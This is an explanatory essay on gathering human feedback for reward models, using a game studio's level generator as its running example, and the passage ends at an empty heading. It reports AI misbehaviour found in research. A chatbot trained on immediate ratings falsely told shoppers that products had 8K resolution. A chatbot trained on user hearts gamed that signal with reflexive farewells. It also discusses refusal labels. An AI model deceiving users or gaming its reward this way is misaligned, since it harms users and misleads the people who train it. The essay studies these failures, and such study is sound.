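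Most studies ask for a judgment straight after the experience, but that judgment can be wrong when the value of an output depends on what happens later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with shopping chatbots. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but can't see which products have it and has to ask the chatbot. The researchers scored the customer's decision: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product without the feature, and, for buying a suitable product, the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $500 when $400 would have been enough scores 0.8.

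Liang and colleagues trained two chatbots from the same language model, using a larger language model to play the customer and supply the labels. The simulated customer compared conversations immediately for one chatbot, but for the other it first learned how the purchase had turned out. The second method is called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) because a model simulates the outcome. Then 200 real people each shopped with one of the chatbots.

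Right after the conversation, the two groups were about equally satisfied, rating the chatbot trained on immediate labels 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained with hindsight 3.69. The researchers then told buyers whether their product met the requirement and asked everyone for a new rating. The immediate-label chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the hindsight chatbot's was 3.71. The average score for decisions was −0.16 with the immediate-label chatbot, worse than if everyone had bought nothing, and 0.43 with the hindsight chatbot. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% with the immediate-label chatbot and 23% with the hindsight chatbot.

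A customer who rates a conversation immediately has to guess how the purchase will go, and the chatbot can influence that guess. Training on immediate labels therefore rewards claims that make customers optimistic, including false ones. One chatbot trained this way said that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. Customers don't have to guess if they give their rating after learning how the purchase went. A studio that used only immediate ratings to compare this chatbot with the one trained on hindsight labels would have missed the problem. The training labels in this study came from simulated customers, so it is evidence about the timing of simulated judgments, although real people used the chatbots.

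It is less clear that later judgments of fun are better. A customer learns later whether a television has 8K resolution, but a player who enjoyed a level on Monday and is indifferent to it on Tuesday wasn't necessarily wrong on Monday. The lesson applies most directly to questions that ask for a prediction, such as "Would you play this again?", where the studio can wait and see whether the player does. The team should also let players finish a level before they rate it, or the generator could learn to make levels that are thrilling at the start and disappointing afterward.

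### Ratings, comparisons and rankings

Players could rate each level from 1 to 5, choose between two levels, or put several in order. They could also pick the best of a set, or the best and the worst. The table shows what each type of answer reveals about four levels, which form six pairs.

| Form of answer | Pairs put in order | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| A rating for each level | Up to six | Differences between levels with the same rating |
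| A choice between two levels | One | Everything about the other two levels |
| A full ranking | Six | How far apart the levels are |
| The best of the four | Three | The order of the other three |
| The best and the worst | Five | The order of the middle two |

All the forms except ratings also fail to record whether any of the levels was good. A player who picks the less boring of two boring levels gives the same answer as one who picks the better of two favorites. The "both" and "neither" options that Pedersen and colleagues offered partly solve this problem. Rankings and best–worst choices give more information per answer and work well for jokes or pictures that raters can see side by side, but a player who has to try four levels before answering may have forgotten the first.

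The usual argument for comparisons is that people give them more consistently than scores, which Christiano and colleagues noticed especially in the robot tasks and in new behaviors such as the backflip. They also tested both forms with artificial labels, which are perfectly consistent. Comparisons still worked much better for the robot tasks, so part of their advantage there had nothing to do with human raters. This was probably because the true rewards varied so much in size that they were hard for a model to predict. For Atari games, neither form was consistently better.

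Research on player experience offers a reason to expect the same with fun. Melhart and colleagues argue in both their studies that feelings are ordinal, meaning people can say which of two experiences was stronger but have no stable scale for how strong each one was. People judge an experience against what came before it, and they get used to things, so a level that earns a 4 after a dull one might earn a 3 after a brilliant one. The researchers cite several studies in which rankings were more reliable than ratings and raters agreed more about them.

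Comparing every pair is laborious, because 10 levels make 45 pairs and 100 levels make 4,950. A reward model can learn from a sample of these pairs. Another option is to collect ratings and keep only their order. In the study of *The Division*, Melhart and colleagues compared different players' questionnaire scores and ignored differences of less than 10%. For competence, this gave about 44,000 training comparisons from 298 players. But it assumes that a player who answers 4 feels more competent than another who answers 3. If people don't use a rating scale consistently, two people are even less likely to use it in the same way. In the arousal study, the researchers compared only moments from the same session, which is safer.

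The best evidence for ratings comes from *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), in which 20 non-experts taught simulated robots. Each spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips, with the two tasks in random order. They gave 14.03 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. Comparisons were especially slow for one robot because the two clips often looked nearly the same. This could easily happen with two levels from the same generator. Participants found comparing more demanding and more discouraging, and felt they did better when rating. Even so, they liked both methods equally, and one preferred comparing because it was more challenging.

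For the two running and swimming robots, policies trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. Both methods also produced a backflip, and the researchers thought the one from ratings looked more like what they wanted. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) trained robots on ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", using only the order of the categories. Its method matched or beat existing methods based on ratings or comparisons.

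These results show that comparisons are not always the better choice, but the tasks were mostly easier to rate than fun. Raters can see whether a robot is moving quickly to the right, and the answer doesn't depend on taste. Only six people taught the backflip. The ratings also had just two categories, so the user study provides little evidence about longer scales. A rating of "good" doesn't show which of two good levels is better, and a generator needs that information once most of its levels are decent. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* suggests starting with ratings and switching to comparisons for fine distinctions. The studio team could do this, or it could ask players both which level was more fun and whether either was worth playing.

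### Strength of preference

Comparisons show which output a rater preferred, but not by how much. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with two chatbots and three requests. One chatbot corrects a dangerous medical error on one request, an improvement worth 100 units to the developer. The other improves spelling and style on the other two requests, worth 0.2 units each. The second chatbot wins two of the three comparisons, although the first is far more valuable. Whitfill and Slocum proved that no training method that uses only comparison labels can find the best available model in every case.

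Researchers usually estimate the strength of a preference from how often people choose one output over another, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Nearly everyone prefers text without an obvious spelling mistake and advice that won't harm them, so the model estimates about the same strength for both preferences, even with more comparisons. For the studio team, a level with an ugly background and one with an invisible trap might each lose 95% of their comparisons.

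The theorem proves that training can go wrong, but not how often it does in practice. Training does make some outputs worse in exchange for improving others. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a model on comparisons and tracked 100 test examples, the model finished worse than it started on 27 of them. The labels contain no information about whether those were the right examples to do worse on.

Their remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Five raters gave more than 25,000 of these hypothetical prices in total. They reported that pricing took about 6–10% longer than just choosing. The price was high for one pair in which the rejected response to a question about data structures was only an error message, and low for another in which both responses were accurate and the preferred one was more formal. Models trained on the prices did better on several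 benchmarks than models trained only on the choices.

Whitfill and Slocum also found that a model trained on prices predicted new prices with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. This shows that the prices weren't just noise, but the test favours the first model because the second was trained without any price data.

The studio team could ask how many of the game's coins a player would pay to swap one level for the other. Players differ in how freely they spend, so the team would need to put their answers on a common scale. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's prices by the standard deviation of those prices, a measure of how widely they vary. This stops big spenders from dominating the reward. It also gives a player who hardly cares about any of the levels as much weight as one who cares a great deal, which the team may or may not want.

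### Labels nobody asked for

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that the pairwise comparisons usual in RLHF give people only a very limited way to communicate what they want. People also judge outputs without being asked, when they vote, click on hearts, complain, quit or come back. These found labels cost little and come from actual users, but people leave them for their own reasons, which may have little to do with quality.

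Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used as their label the heart that people can attach to a message from Meta's chatbot. They chose it partly because it was associated with users coming back. When the share of a new user's messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for a thumbs-up. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart. The team trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which ones would. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts.

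Han and colleagues then trained chatbots on this reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a small weight on hearts raised their rate by 9.7%, and a larger weight by 28%. But the helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16% respectively, and the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8%. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. When one user typed gibberish, the chatbot trained with the larger weight answered with a farewell each time. Both chatbots also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before.

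The reward model already predicted hearts accurately, so collecting more wouldn't have helped. Hearts were a proxy for quality, and users can give one because a message is good or because it comes at the right moment. The absence of a heart is even less informative, because users leave almost every message without one, including the good ones. The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones.

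Users' written replies carry more information than hearts. For *WildReward* (February 2026), Peng, Qi and colleagues inferred how satisfied chatbot users were from their next messages, using a large public collection of conversations. In a sample of 10,000 replies, about 82% contained no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. Most satisfied users just move on to their next request.

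Peng and colleagues had a language model sort the replies into five levels: rejecting the response, correcting an error, unclear, engaging positively with it, and expressing satisfaction. A relevant follow-up question could count as positive engagement. The model chose "unclear" when in doubt. The researchers then relabelled an unclear reply as positive if the user was positive about a response on the same topic within two turns. This added about 12,310 labels, and a check of 20 such cases supported the new label in 90% of them. After dropping the remaining unclear cases, the team had about 186,000 labels on a four-level scale and trained a reward model to predict the level.

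In standard tests, the resulting reward model matched or beat several models trained on comparisons, although it trailed them on some tests. Because its labels are not relative, its scores should also be comparable across requests. It was better than the others at separating welcome from unwelcome responses to unrelated requests, but the test labels came from the same kind of sorting as its training data. With the same amount of data, labels from ten times as many users produced a more accurate model.

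Users also complain when a chatbot is right. If it refuses a dangerous request, the user may be angry, and the reply looks just like a complaint about a bad answer. Peng and colleagues had a language model look for such cases and corrected 572 of the 186,000 labels. In test pairs where refusing was right, their smaller reward model preferred the refusal 28.5% of the time without the correction and 90.4% with it. But when requests were harmless, the correction reduced the model's preference for a helpful answer over a refusal from 97% to 72%.

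The studio team could collect far more replays, early exits and chat messages from its released games than survey answers, but these signals can have causes other than how fun a level is. A player may replay a level to find a hidden bonus, quit because they have run out of time, or curse a boss that was hard but fair, much like the user who is angry about a correct refusal. Before training on any of these signals, the team should ask a few hundred players directly about the same levels and see where their answers disagree with the signals. It should also look for the equivalent of "bye", a feature that increases the signal without making the level better. For instance, a generator could raise replays by killing the player just before the exit.

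### What raters never see

Raters can choose only from the outputs the team shows them, which are called the candidate set. For chatbots, this is usually two to four responses that language models wrote independently. If the responses all share a feature, the labels can't show what people think of it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit, but is offered only an apple and a banana. The label will record which of the two the person preferred, but not that they wanted something else.

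To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel tips, and chose among four responses to each in their own language. The researchers had picked three of the responses to represent opposite values and a balance between them. The fourth was an ordinary response from Meta's Llama model.

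The main analysis used two dimensions from international research on values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress personal autonomy. On the first dimension, a person scored 0 if they always chose the traditional response and 1 if they always chose the secular one. In every country, people's scores were spread widely around the middle.

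The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 leading language models and had an AI judge score the responses in the same way. In English, all 21 models gave almost entirely secular and self-expressive responses. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both. The models matched 41% of human preferences in this sense, which is generous because it includes people whose scores were higher than any model's. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

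Asking a model for several responses hardly helps, because they tend to be similar. On average, only 15% of sets of four included a traditional response, and 30% included one reflecting survival values. Sampling more randomly did not reliably widen the range of values. A grieving user who would like a response that draws on faith may therefore never see one, and the reward model will then learn only from the user's choice among secular responses.

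As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely to appear in the same set. A simple way to do this is to have one model write all four responses together and tell it that they should "represent diverse values". The instruction doesn't name any values, but it raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response from 30% to 53%.

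Zhang and colleagues also tested whether more varied candidate sets let models learn more preferences. Using requests from an earlier dataset, they built one set of independent responses from a single model, one of independent responses from 21 models, and one of contrasting (negatively correlated) responses from a single model. An AI judge then labelled each set as if it held a particular value, for example always preferring the more traditional response. Models fine-tuned on independent responses, whether from one model or 21, beat the original model only about half the time according to the same judge, so they had learned almost nothing. Models fine-tuned on the contrasting responses won about 70–90% of the time.

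This experiment shows that a preference was almost impossible to learn from the usual candidates, even though an AI judge applied it every time. That is a strong result because real people are less consistent. The AI judge both supplied the labels and scored the results, so the experiment doesn't show that people prefer the new models.

The researchers used the method to collect a dataset called Community Alignment. A separate group of 3,603 people from the same five countries made 233,319 comparisons, each time picking the best of four responses. In the first turn of each conversation, three responses were negatively correlated and the fourth was an ordinary one. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 requests, at least ten people judged the same responses, so anyone using the data can see where the raters disagree. In 44% of comparisons, people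 also explained their choice.

The studio's generator has the same problem for a different reason. If the team trains it with conditions like those of Khalifa and colleagues, every *Sokoban* puzzle will take at least 18 steps to solve. Some players might prefer five-step puzzles, but they will never see one, so their labels can only compare the longer ones. The team can't instruct a generator of this kind to produce diverse levels, so they have to create the variety themselves, for example by training several generators with different conditions and showing players a level from each.

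Someone still has to decide which differences to include. Zhang and colleagues chose two dimensions known to divide people around the world, and acknowledge that there are many others. The studio team might vary length and difficulty but never think to offer a level without enemies. If players could answer "neither", the team would at least learn that something was missing, and it might find out what by asking them why.

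Even when software selects the pairs, raters can't compare behaviors that the policy has never tried. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and showed raters the pairs on which the models disagreed most, to avoid wasting labels on obvious cases. In some tasks this worked less well than choosing pairs at random. Both methods drew pairs only from what the policy was already doing.

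## Choosing and instructing the raters

The studio team now has a question and a varied set of levels, and must choose who will answer. It could ask its own designers, hire workers online, pay professional critics, invite its customers or recruit a sample of the general public. The generator will learn to make levels that the chosen group enjoys.

| Raters | Cost | Competence | Whose taste the labels record |
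|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | The time of a few busy people | They know what they are trying to make | Their own |
| Paid crowd | Low hourly rates | They can follow clear instructions in large numbers | People who do online piecework |
| Experts | High hourly rates | They notice details and know what else exists | A profession, or a few of its members |
| Users | Little, once a product is out | They know whether they enjoyed it | Customers who bother to answer |
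| Population sample | Recruitment as well as pay | Many have no experience of the product | The public, if the sample resembles it |

Raters' pay varies widely. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a television writer describes working for five platforms that recruit raters for AI companies. In early 2025, such platforms offered experts $150 an hour. By early 2026, experts were often getting $50 and entry-level workers as little as $16, although one platform, Mercor, says its average is $105. If a player can compare 15 pairs of levels in an hour, 3,000 labels take 200 hours, which would cost the studio $3,200 at $16 an hour and $30,000 at $150 an hour.

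Whether experts are worth nine times as much depends on what the team wants from them. They may be better at predicting what an audience will enjoy, or they may have different tastes.

### Readers and editors of *The New Yorker*

Humor is a good subject for comparing editors' judgments with the public's because *The New Yorker* has collected both for years. Each week the magazine prints a cartoon without a caption, and readers send in about 6,000 suggestions. Editors filter the entries, and volunteers rate the rest on a website. The editors then choose three finalists, and readers pick the winner. Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) published eight years of the volunteers' ratings in *Humor in AI*, with more than 250 million ratings of over 2.2 million captions.

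The website shows the cartoon with a caption and asks visitors how funny the caption is. They can answer "unfunny", "somewhat funny" or "funny", and the caption's score is the average of their answers. *Crowdsourcing interface*, nextml's documentation for the rating site, explains that in most contests an algorithm chooses which captions to show. It bases the choice on the answers so far, which is called adaptive sampling. If the site showed every caption equally often, visitors would spend most of their time on captions that nobody likes.

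The algorithm keeps a plausible range for each caption's true average, and the range narrows as ratings come in. If answers are scored 1, 2 and 3, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6, the uncertainty in the average is about 0.6 / √n after n ratings, or 0.19 after 10 ratings and 0.02 after 1,000. The algorithm collects more ratings for captions that could still turn out to be among the funniest, and rarely returns to one whose whole range lies below the leaders.

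Adaptive sampling finds the best captions efficiently, but it produces uneven training data, with very precise scores for the favorites and scores based on few ratings for weak captions. A level generator starts out producing mostly weak levels, so the studio's reward model also has to tell bad levels from worse ones. If the team uses adaptive sampling, it should still show players some pairs at random. Similarly, in about 25 of the caption contests, some or all of the captions were shown regardless of earlier answers.

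Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2022), in *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, compared the volunteers' favorite captions with the editors'. They paired a favorite with a non-finalist entry for the same cartoon, and two of the researchers and a third person familiar with the project guessed which was the favorite. The three were right 83.7% of the time for the volunteers' favorites and 64.6% of the time for the editors'. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

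Some of this gap would probably appear even if both groups had the same taste, because an average over many voters is steadier than the choice of a few editors. The editors also choose their finalists as a set. In *behind the scenes at the caption contest*, the cartoon editor Bob Mankoff describes picking for "different humor constituencies", with a mainstream joke alongside an absurd one. So an absurd caption that delights a few readers can become a finalist without a high average. The editors' choices still follow some pattern, since a version of the language model GPT-3 trained on past contests predicted them 69.8% of the time, better than the three people did.

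An editor can disagree with the crowd and still recognise what it likes. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, a former cartoon editor of the magazine correctly identified the volunteers' top captions 94% of the time, compared with about 58% for paid crowd workers. The paid workers preferred AI-written captions in 35.4% of comparisons, and the editor in 1.6%.

The paid workers were therefore a poor substitute for the volunteers, who had joined the contest because they liked this kind of cartoon. The paid workers may have had different tastes, missed the references or hurried. Only one editor took the test, but the result gives a studio reason to worry about replacing its customers with cheap online workers. A designer who has watched customers play for years might predict their answers better than those workers could.

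### Teaching a model one audience's taste

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to predict which captions the contest's voters would prefer. For training, they formed 20 pairs of captions for each of 279 cartoons, 5,580 pairs in total. Half the pairs matched a caption from the voters' top ten with one ranked about 1,000th, and the other half matched a caption ranked 30 to 39 with one ranked 300 to 309. The training data also included descriptions of the cartoons and another model's explanations of the jokes.

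On the easier pairs from 100 new cartoons, the trained model chose the higher-ranked caption 82.4% of the time. GPT-4o, with prompting alone, scored 67.3% on the same pairs, although it did better on a smaller sample of them. Five well-known cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts connected with the contest averaged 78%, and the best of them, Mankoff, a co-author of the study, scored 85.3%. On the closer pairs, the trained model scored 63.2% and the experts averaged 61.6%.

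Describing the audience to the model helped much less. Zhou and colleagues wrote nine prompts that each gave GPT-4o a persona. The best prompt, which described a lawyer in her fifties who had grown up with the magazine, raised accuracy from 73.5% to 76.5% on a sample of the test pairs. Telling GPT-4o to be Mankoff made no difference. Describing the studio's customers in a prompt therefore probably won't make a model's ratings match their taste.

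The model reached expert level at predicting which caption voters had ranked higher, which is different from having expert taste. An expert with a good reason to prefer the other caption was marked wrong. The 5,580 pairs also reflected much more human input than their number suggests. Contests like these collected about 445,000 ratings each on average, so the order within each pair was often very reliable. If the studio team asked one player about each of 5,580 pairs of levels, its labels would be far noisier.

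Labels from one audience may also be poor predictors of another's preferences. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026) describes an entry in a competition for programs that write jokes. Tikhonov and Ivanov argue that humor labels are samples of an audience's preferences rather than measurements of objective funniness. To choose among candidate jokes, they trained models on three sets of judgments: votes on Reddit, comparisons by paid assessors, and 2,543 comparisons from Humor Arena, a website where people choose between AI-written one-liners. A language model first compared the jokes in each pair on up to 17 features, such as wordplay or dark humor. They then fitted a simple formula to estimate how much each feature mattered to each audience.

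| Trained on | Accuracy on Reddit | Accuracy on paid assessors | Accuracy on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Paid assessors | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The model trained on Reddit did little better than guessing on the other two audiences. However, the datasets also differ in their jokes and in how people judged them, so taste may not explain the whole drop. The model trained on paid assessors did better on both other audiences than on its own, perhaps because the assessors' labels were less consistent. Some features, such as a clear punchline, mattered to all three audiences. Tikhonov and Ivanov had no labels from the competition's judges, so they used the Humor Arena model as a stand-in. Their entry came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish, so the audiences evidently had something in common.

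### When raters work to a guide

Volunteers in the caption contest say what they find funny, but companies often pay raters to apply a standard that someone else has written. The best-documented example is InstructGPT, which its developers trained partly to match their own preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the process.

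OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Applicants flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs and wrote replies to sensitive requests. The researchers had labelled the same material, and looked for applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time on both the flags and the rankings. They also wanted an average grade of at least 6 out of 7 for the written replies. The cutoffs were flexible, but they favored people who already judged as the researchers did.

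OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Following these instructions, the same person could prefer one answer during training and another during evaluation, even if their taste hadn't changed.

Pairs of these raters agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues then tested the model on a second group, who had not taken the screening test or supplied any training labels. These raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time and preferred InstructGPT to earlier models about as often as the first group did. This suggests that the model had learned more than the quirks of the 40 people who trained it. But the second group came from the same companies as the first, so the result doesn't show that other people would have agreed. In a voluntary survey that 19 raters answered,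 about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi.

Ouyang and colleagues name three groups whose preferences influenced the model: the raters, the researchers who wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions, and the customers whose requests made up much of the data. The paper doesn't claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

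Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to review real conversations with ChatGPT. A contractor reads the user's request, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several responses. One guide defines an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, helps accurately and is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI filters out personal information but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through.

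According to Cox, the documents also show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human. Under the guide, contractors have to mark flattery down even if both they and the users enjoy it. Such labels can correct a fault that users' own reactions would encourage, as long as the people who wrote the guide are right about what counts as a fault.

Employers may hire raters with creative careers but make little use of their judgment. In *I Work in Hollywood*, the writer's first job was to grade a chatbot's replies to people who asked questions such as whether they were lovable. A "bible" set out how the chatbot should respond. The writer graded each reply from 1 to 5 and had to justify the grade, preferably with phrases copied from the scoring guidelines. Managers warned that original wording might confuse the model. On a later project, reviewers graded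 the workers, and those with low scores risked losing the job. Under that system, it is safer to guess what the reviewer wants than to give an honest opinion. This is one person's experience. Personal judgment may have counted for more in the work of the writer's friend, who was earning $150 an hour evaluating scripts for OpenAI.

Journalists do similar work. In 2025 Nieman Lab found several who had taken jobs on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, to supplement or replace their income from journalism. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, journalists who had done such work generally thought AI could not fully reproduce their creativity and judgment. If they are right, an employer who wants the labels to reflect those qualities has to write instructions that let raters use them.

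Some raters have AI do the judging for them. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reported that several contractors on ChatGPT projects had lost their jobs for using AI tools. Labels produced this way are a language model's judgments attributed to a person, and a studio would pay more for them than for labels taken directly from a model.

### Taste, instructions and aims

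A label can depend on the rater's own taste, the rating instructions, and the employer's goals. Suppose a game studio wants people to buy its next game and instructs raters to favor levels that a beginner can finish. A rater who loves difficult levels follows the instructions and chooses the easier of two levels. That label is correct under the instructions, but it doesn't show which level the rater enjoyed more, and it helps the studio only if easier levels lead people to buy the next game.

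The raters and the guide can fail separately, and more labels won't fix every failure. The team can catch raters who ignore the guide by comparing their labels with labels the team made itself. If the guide doesn't serve the studio's aim, even raters who follow it exactly will produce thousands of unhelpful labels, and the team will find out only by watching what customers do. To learn about the raters' own taste, the team has to ask them directly. It could ask two questions about the same pair, "Which did you enjoy more?" and "Which better fits the guide?", and see how often the answers differ.

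Some employers publish their aims. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out the company's rules for its models and the goals and trade-offs behind them. Outsiders can compare a model's behavior with such a document and object to a rule. But the document doesn't show them how contractors interpret the rules in a particular case, and contractors' guides are usually confidential.

### Opinions in trained models

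When a chatbot answers questions about politics or religion, the choice of raters could affect which opinions millions of people read. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys of Americans to nine language models. The study compared the probability that a model assigned to each answer with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The distance measure took the order of the answers into account, so "strongly agree" was closer to "agree" than to "disagree".

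OpenAI's models trained on human feedback gave answers closer to the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthy Americans than models without that training did. One of them assigned more than 99% probability to approving of President Biden's performance, so its answers reflected almost none of the disagreement among people. People over 65 and the widowed were among the groups the models represented poorly.

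Santurkar and colleagues noted that the shift was consistent with what OpenAI had reported about InstructGPT's raters, who were mostly young and well educated. But the models also differed in their training text and instructions, so the comparison can't show that the raters' opinions caused the shift. A later study suggests another possible cause. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. The models also gave higher scores to left-leaning political statements, although the training wasn't meant to teach political preferences.

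The form of the question also affects the answers. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that models often answered political questions differently when they could write freely than when they had to choose an option. Multiple-choice surveys of models may therefore be a poor guide to what users read. The Community Alignment study analysed ordinary responses instead, and still found that they reflected a much narrower range of values than people hold.

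### What people ask of a chatbot

One remedy would be to recruit a more varied group of raters. For PRISM, a dataset published in 2024, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who described themselves and what they wanted from AI. Most then talked with several of 21 language models and rated the responses. The dataset links each rating to the person who gave it, so researchers can see whose preferences a given selection of raters would include or leave out.

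PRISM's 1,500 participants came from 75 countries, an average of only 20 per country. The samples from Britain and the United States match the census, but those from other countries don't, and all the participants were English-speaking online workers. PRISM is useful for showing that people differ, but a small group of such workers can't represent a whole country.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what the PRISM participants wrote when asked to instruct a chatbot in two to five sentences. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and no other value came up in even a quarter. But participants meant different things by truth. Some wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, others wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and a few wanted unpopular or politically incorrect facts. Two raters who both value truthfulness could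 therefore choose opposite answers to a disputed question.

Participants disagreed on some points. About 15% mentioned whether a chatbot should seem human, and of these, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Restrictions on content came up in 11% of answers, of which 65% were in favor and 23% against. Many people attached conditions, for example that a chatbot should not sound human "unless otherwise asked". A comparison of two responses can't record such a condition unless the request happens to test it.

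These percentages show what came to mind, not how much people cared about it. The answers averaged 40 words, so someone who left out truthfulness may still have taken it for granted. The question suggested that people might want different behavior in different situations, which probably prompted some of the conditions in their answers. Sorting the answers also took some judgment, and two researchers who coded the same sample agreed only moderately.

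A company can know that users want the truth and still be unable to build a model that always provides it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale are therefore wrong to infer from the persistence of false answers in well-funded models that training fails to identify what people want. Their evidence on disagreement among users is stronger. A single reward model can't satisfy both the people who want a chatbot to seem human and those who find that creepy, unless it learns who is asking.

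### Asking the public for rules

Two companies have asked members of the public to help write the standard that a model is trained to meet. Anthropic did this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) reports the results. Anthropic trains its models partly on the verdicts of an AI judge that applies a written list of principles, called a constitution. The project replaced the company's own list with one from the public.

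About 1,000 Americans, chosen to be broadly representative in age, gender, income and region, used a website called Polis to vote on statements about how an AI should behave. They proposed 1,127 statements of their own and cast 38,252 votes. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and the researchers kept statements that both groups supported. They merged duplicates, rewrote the remaining statements as principles and trained a model on them.

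About half of the ideas in the public constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. A model trained on it was about as good at language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and people found it about as helpful and harmless. It showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, such as age and disability. The project therefore changed how a model behaved, although this was a research model and not the one Anthropic was selling.

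The researchers still decided who could take part, which statements to remove and how much agreement was enough. Their method also left out the most contentious questions, leaving those choices to the company. For instance, the two groups disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good above individual rights, so the researchers added no principle on either side to the constitution.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had more than 1,000 people around the world rank responses to sensitive requests and explain their rankings. It then had a language model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Where the rankings differed, OpenAI drafted changes to the Model Spec. Staff adopted some and rejected or postponed others, including a proposal to allow political content tailored to an audience.

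This project changed the rules, but a model's behavior would change only after OpenAI trained it on the new ones. In both projects, the public could influence the standard but couldn't overrule the company. Players who answer a game studio's survey are in roughly the same position, but much more is at stake when the product gives political or medical advice to hundreds of millions of people.

### Experts, users or the public

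Experts notice things that others miss. A level designer can see that a jump is unfair only because the camera hides the landing, while a player may just feel annoyed. The best caption experts could also predict a large audience's preferences well. But experts still differ in taste. Two of the experts in the study by Zhou and colleagues would choose the same caption in about 77% of the easier pairs and 68% of the closer ones. A studio that hired only one expert would train its generator on that person's preferences.

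Users are worth asking because they have to live with the result, and nobody else can say whether they enjoyed it. But existing users already like the product. Someone who quit the studio's last game because it was too hard won't label the next one, so levels could become harder with each round of labels. Users can also reward things that harm them later, like the shoppers who were pleased with a chatbot until they learned what they had bought. The team can reduce the first problem by recruiting people who stopped playing, and the second by asking users again later.

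A sample of the public makes most sense when an output affects people who never chose to use the product. A popular chatbot's political answers can influence elections, which affect everyone, so there is a good argument for consulting people who don't use it. Many of them will know little about the question, but organisers can give them information and time to discuss it. A more serious problem is that majorities can be wrong or unfair to minorities, and a representative sample would reproduce this. Some limits therefore have to come from elsewhere, such as the law.

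To define what makes a platform game fun, the studio team should rely on its intended players, including some who have stopped playing or never started, rather than the general public. Its designers should write the rating guide and check unclear cases. If the team is considering paid rewards that might encourage children to gamble, it should also consult parents and child psychologists, because players' enjoyment doesn't settle whether to include them.

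The team will have to repeat the exercise because tastes change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) reports simulations in which AI assistants relying on outdated information about their users' values could hold people back from adapting to new circumstances. A level generator has far less influence, but players who have finished a hundred of its levels may want something different from the people who labelled the first ten.

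## Calculating a reward from the labels

After players compare the levels, the Bradley–Terry model turns their choices into scores. A neural network then uses these scores to predict how levels that nobody has played would score.

### Scoring three levels

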